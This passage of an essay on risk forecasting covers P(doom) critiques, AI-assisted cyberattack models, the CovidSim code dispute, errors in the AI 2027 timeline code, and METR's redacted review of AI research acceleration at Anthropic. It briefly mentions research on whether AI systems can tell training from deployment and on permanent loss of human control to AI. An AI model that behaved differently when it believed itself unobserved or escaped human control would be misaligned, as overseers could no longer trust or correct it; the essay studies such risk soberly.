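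A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, divides an opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to one. An expert who assigns these 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would give a probability of 25%, and so would an expert who assigns them 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, despite having hardly any evidence. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

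### Step-by-step models of cyberattack

Ignorance matters less for risks that have a history. Lohn points out that computer intrusions are common enough to provide statistics, and that analysts can trace how one step of an intrusion leads to the next. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) makes a related case for forecasting smaller losses of money and life, which people can observe and which might reveal something about the larger risks.

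*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes the steps in nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk from each kind when attackers make little or no use of AI. They put the steps into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They then chose measurable indicators of AI ability and estimated how much each level of ability would help an attacker at each step.

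A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Attackers make 2,000 attempts a year. Half get into the target's network, a tenth of those spread through it, and half of those steal something, so 50 attacks succeed. At $2 million each, victims lose $100 million. If AI raises the chance of breaking in from 50% to 60%, losses rise to $120 million. If it raises the chance of spreading from 10% to 20%, losses double to $200 million. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) makes the same point about bottlenecks like this one, which evaluators can use to decide which AI abilities are worth testing.

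The multiplication is the same as Carlsmith's and carries the same danger of treating dependent steps as independent. But here people can count the attacks and the losses. If victims actually lose $1 billion a year, the modellers know that at least one input is badly wrong. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicts $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figures will soon show how accurate those predictions were, but not how much of the total was due to AI.

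AI's contribution is also the least measured part of the cyber models. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated it in a Delphi study, which collects and revises expert judgments over several rounds, but they covered only one of the nine scenarios. The researchers experimented with language models to produce more estimates, and one expert checked the results for implausible values. Controlled trials comparing attackers with and without AI would be a much better source.

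### Which inputs data could narrow

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with the fatality rate of COVID-19 and largely solved it within months. In March 2020 Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4%, because nobody knew how many mild infections testing had missed. Antibody surveys then estimated that number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country of 50 million has had 27,000 deaths, and that 600 people in a random sample of 10,000 have antibodies. About 3 million people have then been infected, so the fatality rate is 0.9%. The sampling error on 600 positive tests is about 8% either way, which narrows the range to 0.83% to 0.98%, ignoring errors in the test or the death count.

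That was possible because there had already been many infections and deaths. Researchers likewise have enough cases to measure some inputs to AI risk forecasts, such as how often attacks succeed, how much AI helps the attackers, and what the damage costs. They can also test parts of Carlsmith's argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks that argument into narrower questions, such as whether AI systems know that they are AI systems and can tell training from deployment.

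There will probably be more data on serious accidents as well. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Estimating the risk of extinction from those events would be much harder than counting them. A higher rate of small asteroid impacts means a higher rate of large ones, but a run of serious AI accidents might mean that people are losing control of AI, or it might frighten governments into preventing anything worse. Carlsmith gave such warnings as one reason the fourth premise might be false.

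The premises that are easiest to check have limited effect on the final estimate. If the first two turned out to be true, Carlsmith's original 5% would rise only to about 10%. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise with the superforecasters' 5% would cut the original estimate to 0.6%, but nobody can observe how often a trillion-dollar AI failure leads to a permanent loss of human control until at least one such failure has happened.

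## Release the code and check that it matches the write-up

Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six published numbers, so anyone can check it with a calculator. Most epidemic and timeline models are computer programs, and a reader who has only the results and a description of the method must trust that the program matches the description. Publishing the program removes only some of that need for trust, because a program can run without error messages and still differ from its description or give the wrong answer.

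### Report 9 without its code

Ferguson and colleagues published Report 9 on 16 March 2020 without the code for CovidSim. Ferguson's reason, according to The Spectator Australia, was that the code was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. It was about 15,000 lines long, reportedly in a single file, and the team had adapted it from decades of earlier models. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who reviewed the dispute in Communications of the ACM, writes that Ferguson also said bringing the software up to professional standards would have delayed the report.

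That justified not rewriting the program before 16 March, but not withholding it afterwards. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine moved faster. Its paper on similar policy questions was dated 1 April, and on 9 April Stephen Eglen (2020), a Cambridge computational neuroscientist, recorded in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008* that he had rerun the code. The computing took several days, but the rest was mostly straightforward.

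Imperial worked with Microsoft, the code-hosting company GitHub and a Royal Society initiative to rebuild CovidSim, and released the new version in April. The original was still unreleased in October, according to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, a study by Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) in the medical journal *The BMJ*. The video game developer John Carmack, who helped with the rewrite, welcomed the publication of the new version. But in posts that a programmers' forum copied under the title *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, he called it a "release" rather than a "live" repository, meaning that outsiders could read the finished program but couldn't follow the changes that had led to it. Wooldridge thinks that Imperial's apparent reluctance to publish the original fuelled conspiracy theories.

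On 6 May, a former Google engineer writing under the pseudonym Sue Denim (2020) attacked the new version in *Code Review of Ferguson’s Model* on the website Lockdown Sceptics, claiming that the code "produces critically different results, even for identical starting seeds and parameters". Ten days later, the Telegraph article *Coding that led to lockdown was 'totally unreliable'* (2020) quoted scientists who called the program a "buggy mess". The next day, The Sunday Telegraph's *Imperial’s programming could go down as the most devastating software mistake* (2020) compared the code with the error that destroyed a NASA spacecraft in 1962.

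The same edition carried a reply that the case for lockdown rested on the scientific consensus that the virus spread easily and killed more than 0.5% of the people it infected, not on any mathematical model. This argument holds for the headline number. The final-size equation gives about half a million deaths from R0 and the fatality rate alone, so a bug in the 15,000 lines of code can't have created that figure. Even a fatality rate of 0.5% would mean about 285,000 deaths among 57 million infected people. The argument is less convincing for Report 9's comparison of policies, because no simple equation can confirm which combination of measures works best.

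### Which complaints affected the results

The critics raised many complaints at once, and they were not equally serious.

| Complaint about CovidSim | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Few comments, an unsuitable programming language, one huge file | None directly, but the code is harder to check |
| Too few automatic tests | None directly, but errors are more likely to survive |
| Assumptions buried in the code and input files | Possible, and hard for a reader to notice |
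| Different results from the same random seed | Real, but typically about 5% in total deaths |

Wooldridge considers the complaints about style superficial, because they concern how the software looks rather than what it does. Missing tests are more worrying, since a programmer who changes one part of a large program can easily break another. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes Carmack, somewhat reassuringly, as saying that the bugs people found were generally in unused parts of the program.

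CovidSim uses "random" numbers to decide who infects whom. The computer takes these numbers from a long sequence, and a starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. Two runs with the same seed and inputs should therefore produce exactly the same epidemic. If they don't, a modeller who changes an assumption and gets a different result can't be sure that the assumption caused it.

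Researchers in Edinburgh found a case of this in CovidSim, which can save its network of households, schools and workplaces to a file so that later runs don't have to rebuild it. When the team ran the program twice, changing only whether it built or loaded the network, the results were "quite different". Holsti, a software engineer who discussed the review on a programming forum, explained that the program used its random numbers differently depending on this option. If building the network uses the first million random numbers, the epidemic starts with the next one, whereas a run that loads the network might start the epidemic with the first. The two epidemics then differ by chance, though both are legitimate simulations.

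Holsti called this a bug rather than non-determinism, in which identical runs can give different answers. He was right about this example, but the older program did have a non-deterministic part. It assigned people to schools and workplaces in several parallel processes, so the assignments could depend on which process finished first. Imperial later moved this work into a single process.

Rice and colleagues found that between runs with different random numbers, total deaths varied by around 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. When infections double every five days, as they do at an R0 of 2.4, a five-day shift can double or halve the number of infections on a given date. Two runs can therefore look very different in the middle of an epidemic and still end with nearly the same death toll. CovidSim's developers told the Edinburgh team that the model was "stochastic", meaning that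 it includes chance. Chance explains why runs with different seeds differ, but not why using a saved file changes the result.

### What CODECHECK checked

Eglen co-founded CODECHECK, a project that reruns the code behind scientific papers and issues a certificate if the results match. He and Kacper Kornet reran Report 9's simulations on a high-performance computer at Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, according to the department. The certificate is dated 29 May (CODECHECK, 2020), and the universities announced it in June.

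Eglen's output was identical to the output that Ferguson had obtained from the same released code. His results differed slightly from the numbers published in March, mostly by less than 5%. According to Imperial College London, they differed because the team had made the program deterministic and changed the population data, and because the new figures were averages of ten runs, while Report 9 had used only one.

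Chance alone could account for most of those differences. If single runs typically vary by 5%, the average of ten runs varies by 5%/√10, or about 1.6%. A single run would then typically differ from such an average by the square root of 5² + 1.6², or a little over 5%. This is reassuring, but it also means the comparison couldn't have detected an error that changed a single published figure by 2% or 3%.

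A few differences were larger. Edeling, Crommelin and colleagues report that the new version gives 9,500 deaths for a strict scenario in which Report 9 gave 8,700, an increase of 9%. Chance probably matters more in that scenario because strict measures keep infections low.

Edeling, Crommelin and colleagues also had access to the original program. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service but not on a Linux machine, and they didn't investigate why because Imperial no longer supported the program. So the original program did produce the published numbers, but only someone with private access and the right computing environment could confirm it.

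### Four questions about a model's code

A person who wants to rely on a program needs to ask four separate questions:

- Does it run again and give the same numbers?
- Does it do what the text says it does?
- Is it free of serious errors?
- Does it describe the world?

CODECHECK tested only whether the code runs again. A program that printed "510,000 deaths" regardless of its inputs would also pass. The University of Cambridge and Chawla (2020), in the *Nature* news story *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, both stated plainly that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Imperial was less careful. A few months later, in *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, Scheuber wrote on Imperial's website that the check had confirmed the "reproducibility and quality" of the code, although it had confirmed only the reproducibility.

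Checking that a program matches its description requires comparing the two closely or writing a new program from the description alone. In the course of their own work, Rice and colleagues found that Report 9 describes "place closure" as covering universities as well as schools, but the input file for one combination of measures closes only the schools. They mention this in a parenthesis and don't estimate its effect on the results. Rerunning the same file would repeat the omission, so a certificate of reproducibility doesn't rule out this kind of fault.

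CovidSim received an unusually thorough check for errors, though nobody can prove that a program of its size has no serious ones. Professional programmers examined it with code-analysis tools, and research groups in Cambridge, Edinburgh and Amsterdam ran it themselves. They found faults, but none that overturned Report 9's main conclusions. Wooldridge concluded that the criticism of Imperial's software practices was perhaps justified, but that the code was not fundamentally flawed.

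A successful rerun is little evidence that a model describes the world correctly, as another Imperial model shows. In June 2020, Eglen reran the team's code for estimating how well lockdowns and other measures had worked across Europe, and certified the result in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*. The check was easy because the team had supplied all the code and a Dockerfile, which recreates the software environment on another computer. Swedish researchers later argued in *Nature* that the same model had "fundamental shortcomings" and couldn't support its published conclusions, as Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports. They were disputing the model's assumptions, which Eglen's check of the arithmetic had not tested.

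### What the release made possible

Once CovidSim was public, people outside epidemiology could use it to investigate their own questions. Rice and colleagues, who work in physics and computer simulation at Edinburgh, wanted to explain a strange result that few readers had noticed in the tables of Ferguson and colleagues' Report 9. Adding school closures to a package of case isolation, household quarantine and social distancing by people over 70 increased the total number of deaths.

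The Edinburgh team used the input files Ferguson had supplied and averaged ten runs of 800 simulated days. The measures lasted about three months in most of these simulations and a month longer in some. The team reproduced the result and could explain it by separating infections by age.

Without school closures, the simulated epidemic comes in a single wave. It infects mostly young people, and older people keep their distance while it passes. With school closures, the first wave is much smaller, so most young people are still susceptible when schools reopen. Infections then rise among the young, and many people are still infectious when the over-70s stop distancing. This causes a third and deadlier peak among older people. The closures reduce demand for intensive care in the first wave but lead to more deaths later.

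Having the code also let the team test a rival explanation, that children at home infect older relatives instead of classmates. Raising the infection rate within households to an extremely high level made almost no difference.

The finding depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions that the government lifts the measures after a few months and never brings them back, and that no vaccine arrives. Britain did bring restrictions back, and vaccination began in December 2020. A retired doctor's response to the journal, *The study conclusions may be misleading*, pointed out that a hurried reader could miss these assumptions. One of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would apply the remarks about universities to the outbreaks then spreading through them. The study shows that Report 9 contained a trade-off between reducing hospital demand early and reducing deaths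 later, which ministers ought to have known about, but it doesn't show that closing schools in March 2020 increased deaths.

Rice and colleagues also found that CovidSim could match the recorded deaths well with an R0 of about 3.0 to 3.5 rather than 2.4, though they acknowledged that changing other inputs might work too. Graeme Ackland, one of the team, wrote that with hindsight the model had proved "remarkably accurate". That is generous, because validation means checking a model's output against observations that nobody used to fit it, and the researchers chose R0 after seeing the deaths. The better fit suggests that the model's structure was serviceable but that R0, one of its most important inputs, was too low in March.

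### The code of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* published its timeline code with the forecast, which Imperial had not done. The code was only about 300 lines long, and outsiders soon began to change it. A Reddit user cut the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds, which left the most likely date for a superhuman coder unchanged but moved the median to 2035.

The most likely date and the median responded differently because the simulation mixed several growth curves. On the superexponential curve, the starting point hardly matters. On the exponential curve, starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each, without any speedup from AI. So the test exposed an oddity in one part of the model, but the forecast as a whole did depend on its starting point.

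Public code doesn't guarantee that somebody will read it closely. *The practical value of flawed models* describes its author's own quick experiment with the program, which involved setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. The post says this quick look missed many of the problems that titotal described in June 2025 after comparing the code with the text.

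Rerunning the same code did not always give the same results. Titotal noticed that the program seemed to use the computer's current date as its starting point, so its forecast might change from one day to the next. When the forecasters reran the original model for their reply, the results differed slightly from the published ones because the program draws a new random sample of inputs each time. Both faults are small, and setting a fixed start date and random seed would correct them.

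More seriously, the code didn't match the write-up. The forecasters' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", started with the date when AI would equal the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put that date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% probability. Titotal searched the code for this calculation and didn't find it. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

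AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* denies that the forecasters misrepresented anything. They had given reasons in the text for departing from the fitted curve, and had printed their own dates, which differed and so couldn't all have come from one calculation. Titotal had also accused them of leaving the hand-set dates out of the write-up, but withdrew the charge after finding the dates in a table. The forecasters accepted that the text was unclear, and added a sentence saying that the curve had informed their dates but not fully determined them. They don't seem to have been deceptive, but a reader who saw a method named after benchmarks, with a curve fitted to benchmark scores, would naturally assume that the scores set the date.

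Sometimes the text was too vague to check the code against. The code used a formula that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research. Lifland had not intended this, but the write-up contained almost no equations, and the forecasters concede that it wasn't precise enough to prove what he had meant. If the text had included the intended equation, any reader with the code could have found the bug.

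### The graph that did not come from the model

The most widely shared picture of the forecast was a graph of time horizons curving upwards to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Scott Alexander called the curve the prediction of *AI 2027*. When new AI models came out, Daniel Kokotajlo posted that it was too early to tell, but the data seemed consistent with the prediction.

Titotal did not find the graph in the published code. According to the graph's caption, each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest AI models in METR's data. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it.

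Well after that critique, the forecasters found that the curve didn't match its own caption either. Their code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself. For example, a horizon of 8 seconds has a base-2 logarithm of 3. Doubling the horizon gives 16 seconds, but doubling the logarithm gives 64 seconds, and doubling it again gives 68 minutes. As a result, the published curve rose too fast in 2025, though it reached about the same place by the start of 2027.

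The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and conceded that it should have plotted a real run of the model or labelled the graph more clearly. Lifland had meant to replace the curve but ran out of time before publication. The group still thinks titotal made too much of the graph. It points out that the graph illustrated the story and that it never presented the curve as the model's output. It also argues that the mistake weakened its own case, because the model's central path was lower than the published curve in 2025, and the new AI models would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines next to that lower path.

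That argument is probably correct about the direction of the error, but it doesn't excuse comparing new data with a curve the model hadn't produced, which is a poor test of the model. The bug also went unnoticed for months, although the forecast had close and hostile readers, because the published code they were reading didn't include the code for the graph.

### What to release

Errors often enter between the model and the chart. At the end of October 2020, British civil servants were preparing projections of hospital admissions and deaths for a Downing Street briefing. A spreadsheet bug pushed the top of the range above the peak of the first wave, according to the Science Museum Group's *Coronavirus virtual pandemics*. The public would have seen a wrong number even if the modellers' own programs had been flawless. A modeller can prevent this with a script that turns the model's output into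 the published figure without any copying by hand.

The table sets out what a forecaster should release on the day the forecast appears.

| Release | What it should include | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact version behind the published numbers, with fixed seeds and a fixed start date | Imperial released a rewritten CovidSim, not the original |
| Inputs with sources | Every value and range, and whether it came from data, another paper or the forecaster's judgment | *AI 2027* showed a fitted curve but used dates set by hand |
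| Version history | Every change since publication, with its date and its effect on the result | Lifland updated the *AI 2027* model in June 2025 without announcing it |
| A script for each figure | Code that draws the graph directly from the model's output | The *AI 2027* graph and the Downing Street spreadsheet |
| A licence to test | Permission to run the code, change it and publish what happens | None of these disputes turned on it, but code without a licence leaves outsiders unsure what they may do |

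Forecasters may not have the right to release all of their inputs. The original CovidSim used population data that Imperial couldn't share, so the public version uses an open dataset instead. A forecaster in that position should publish the results from both datasets, so that readers can see how much the substitution changes them.

Forecasters can also pay people to look for mistakes. The AI Futures Project advertised rewards for criticism and paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for the corrections that caused most of the two-year shift in its median.

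## Compare several models and let outsiders review them

Readers who correct a model's code usually leave its basic structure unchanged. Testing how much a result depends on that structure requires another model, preferably one built independently. Britain had a committee of rival modellers doing this throughout the pandemic, but most people remember only Imperial's model and Professor Neil Ferguson.

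### How SPI-M-O reached agreement

SPI-M-O brought together academics from several universities, with civil servants as its secretariat. Medley, its chair, describes its work in *A consensus of evidence*. Officials sent questions, and Medley considered whether the groups had the data and resources to answer them. The groups compared their models and their readings of the same data. Members challenged one another's assumptions so routinely that they shortened "tell me why I'm wrong" to TMWIW. The secretariat then wrote a consensus statement setting out what the members could agree on, including how unsure they were. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) weighed the statement alongside evidence from fields such as virology and clinical medicine.

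Medley valued this procedure as a form of peer review and a way to stop one modeller's policy preferences from biasing the evidence. Groupthink was a worry, but Medley found rivalry between the groups just as hard to manage, because they were used to competing for grants and wanted to publish first.

Reaching agreement also took time. Ferguson (2023) writes in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that Imperial published its first estimate of the infection fatality rate on 11 February 2020. SPI-M-O wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and didn't include an estimate in a consensus statement until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows about fourteenfold in those 19 days. SAGE then compromised by using Imperial's estimate as its reasonable worst case. Planners regard a worst case as unlikely almost by definition, so the label gave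 them reason to doubt a figure that Imperial meant seriously. Ferguson thinks this may have contributed to the slow response, though he is not a neutral witness because the estimate came from his own team.

### Why the public saw one model

In the first weeks there were few models to compare. Ferguson told the public inquiry that only Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine then had well-developed models for testing the effects of restrictions. Those two groups also seem to have received daily hospital data from 16 March, while others waited longer. Thomas House, a modeller at Manchester, told the inquiry that Imperial was "overwhelmingly dominant" throughout. Ferguson disputes this, pointing out that Imperial was never SAGE's only source and that no other country consulted so many groups. Both descriptions can be true, because SAGE could consult many groups and still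 depend on two of them at the most important times.

Publication widened the imbalance, because Imperial released Report 9 under its own name on 16 March, while the government began publishing SAGE's advice only on 29 May. In between, journalists had a paper with a striking number and an author who gave interviews, but no agreed statement to compare them with. Medley writes that SPI-M-O's job was to inform government rather than the public, and civil servants largely wrote its statements for other civil servants. That arrangement is reasonable until a government closes the schools, but from then on the public needs to know whether other modellers agree.

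### What the official reviews found

Modellers can't judge which policy is best unless they know its goal. openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'* reports that Medley told the inquiry the government had not shared its plans or explained what it would count as success. Every epidemic model must assume something about what the government will do next, so the modellers had to guess. The Cabinet Office began sending people to SPI-M-O's meetings only in January 2021. The modellers then gathered that ministers wanted to avoid another major surge, and could advise them to lift restrictions slowly enough to measure the effect of each step.

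Ferguson thinks SAGE might have concluded a little faster that Britain needed suppression if ministers had said at the outset that hospitals must not run out of capacity. Earlier British plans had assumed, sometimes without stating it, that hospitals would ration care severely.

In October 2021 the health and science committees of the House of Commons concluded that the early "slow and gradualist" policy had been wrong, and that too few people had challenged the scientific advice behind it. Ferguson denies that SAGE suffered from groupthink but can see why its minutes gave that impression, since they emphasised agreement over disagreement. He concedes that nobody formally compared the consequences of overreacting with those of reacting too little. The committees' criticism still partly holds, because ministers who receive only the agreed text have little basis for challenging it, even if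 the scientists argued freely in the meeting.

The inquiry made 19 recommendations in its Module 2 report of November 2025, the source of the 23,000 figure. Four concern expert advisers: a register of experts that the government refreshes through open calls, places at SAGE for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, prompt publication of advice and minutes, and better support for the scientists. In these four, the inquiry does not call for competing models or for ministers to explain their aims to modellers.

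In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) broadly accepted the report. It promised to improve during 2026 how it selects experts, but described open calls as a longer-term ambition. It will publish SAGE papers "as and when appropriate", and the government of the day will judge whether disclosure could do harm. A wider register of experts may be more useful than it seems, because an outsider is more likely to question an assumption that all the modellers share. The discretion over publication is more worrying, because the government would be deciding whether to publish papers that might discredit its own policies.

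### What agreement between models shows

When groups with different methods get similar answers, the result probably isn't due to one group's bug or odd choice of method. But their agreement isn't evidence that anything they share, such as an assumption, is correct. The four groups behind the chart of 31 October 2020 started from the same assumptions, and all overestimated deaths for 1 November.

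A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared evidence matters. Suppose that an error in the evidence common to all AI timelines typically shifts their dates by two years, and that each model also has an unrelated error of its own, also typically two years. One model is then typically off by √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 years. Averaging ten models shrinks the unrelated part to 2/√10, or 0.6 years, but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average is still typically off by about 2.1 years. Averaging just two models that are each typically off by 2.8 years but share no error would do slightly better, at 2.0 years. The ten models' dates differ only because of their unrelated errors, so the spread of those dates can't be used to estimate the shared error.

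### Which AI timelines are independent

The many AI timelines draw on only a few kinds of evidence. The table compares five methods and shows which assumptions influence each one most.

| Method | Main evidence | Where it puts its weight | What it shares with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Trends in compute and algorithms; estimates of computation in brains | Growth of effective compute | Its framework, with Davidson's model |
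| Davidson's model | The same trends, plus AI's help with research | How much research AI can already do | Bio Anchors' framework |
| AI Futures Model | METR's time horizons | How much easier each doubling gets, and AI's help with research | METR's tasks |
| Coding uplift | Staff surveys and a METR experiment | How much AI helps programmers today | METR and Anthropic as sources |
| Revenue | AI companies' sales | Whether recent growth continues | Anthropic's large share of the growth |

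One way to test whether forecasts are independent is to suppose that a piece of evidence is wrong and see which forecast dates change. If METR's tasks exaggerate progress and time horizons double half as fast, an exponential forecast of 45 months becomes 90, but Bio Anchors and a revenue forecast don't change. By this test, effective compute, time horizons and revenue are three fairly separate kinds of evidence, while *AI 2027* and its successors are mostly one kind.

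Revenue is the economic evidence least tied to benchmarks, because customers pay for what AI does for them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Todd explains that much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold.

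Suppose one company has annual sales of $9 billion that triple each year, while another has $1 billion that grow tenfold. Their combined sales rise from $10 billion to $37 billion, $181 billion and $1,243 billion over the next three years. Annual growth in the combined sales rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.9-fold, although each company's growth rate stays the same. As Todd writes, the useful question is whether Anthropic can keep its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

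Different methods can also produce similar dates by accident, because they often forecast different milestones, such as transformative AI in Bio Anchors and a superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's three methods forecast the same milestone and give similar dates, but all three use inputs that Kokotajlo chose. A more convincing test would have separate teams choose their inputs without seeing one another's results, then explain the differences.

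### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Comparing models from separate teams doesn't help when only one team has the data. The most important recent evidence about AI timelines comes from inside Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only detailed outside account of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed around 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they examined records of unreleased AI models but did not ask to test the models.

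| Question | METR's answer | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are its models improving on well-specified tasks than from March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| How much of the current speed-up comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, a subjective guess | The main reasons for the guess |
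| Will anything prevent more acceleration over the next year? | No obvious bottleneck | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It thought factors unrelated to AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI, combining many benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method that puts each AI's ability and each test's difficulty on one scale, so the AIs needn't all take the same tests. METR compared the slope of Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, as it would be if scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19.

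The 95% interval around that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in the scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio, because the earlier slope is the denominator.

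The index alone is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's judgment that the true figure is about 2 depends heavily on evidence that nobody else can check, and its own team was not unanimous. Little of this doubt reached the public. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that development was moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

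### One measurement behind several forecasts

Other forecasters quickly built on METR's number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, starts from the growth of effective compute. For that growth to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast as normal if they usually supply half of it and larger training runs the rest, or two and a half times as fast if they usually supply two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

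Algorithmic progress itself needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

If experimental compute stays the same, labour must then become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the required increase to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

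The exponent of 0.5 is a structural assumption that strongly affects the result. If labour's exponent were 0.3, tripling the pace would take a 39-fold increase in productivity, and if it were 0.7, it would take only a fivefold increase. Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits the 12-fold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff. That figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR considered it very loose evidence.

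METR's assessment also prompted Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward, and Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on a draft of Cotra's article. Cotra's estimate and the revised dates both rely on the same measurement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the withheld evidence turned out to be weak, both forecasts would lose much of their support.

### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

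METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. According to METR, the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other AI developers.

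Anthropic also declined to give the British Parliament the unredacted report. A House of Commons committee wrote to the company on 27 November, and White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later. White described the missing information as highly commercially sensitive, accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and wrote that the company was still assessing the trade-off.

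The explanation is somewhat persuasive, because anyone worried that AI research is moving too fast has a reason not to publish instructions for speeding it up. But a technique that would help competitors is also a trade secret, so a developer would make the same redactions to protect safety or profit, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular case.

One omission is harder to defend on either ground. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. A doubling is a warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Telling readers how close the estimate was would hardly have helped a rival build anything. METR's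 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgment. It kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's AI. It has also criticised the company before, concluding in May that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

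There are also reasons for caution. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. The finding may also have suited Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, because investors may welcome news of faster research.

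Withholding evidence did less damage to METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report could state that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. As AI takes over more of the research, companies will probably most want to withhold the evidence that best measures the risk.

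### How outsiders could check the reviewer

The most direct remedy is a second review by named experts from another organisation, with the same access as METR. They should record their own estimates before seeing METR's and publish any disagreement. SPI-M-O's members could challenge one another because they had comparable data, whereas nobody outside METR and Anthropic can challenge METR's estimate in this way. Both teams would still share any errors in the internal records, but comparing their estimates could show whether the conclusion of "about twice" depends on who reads the evidence.

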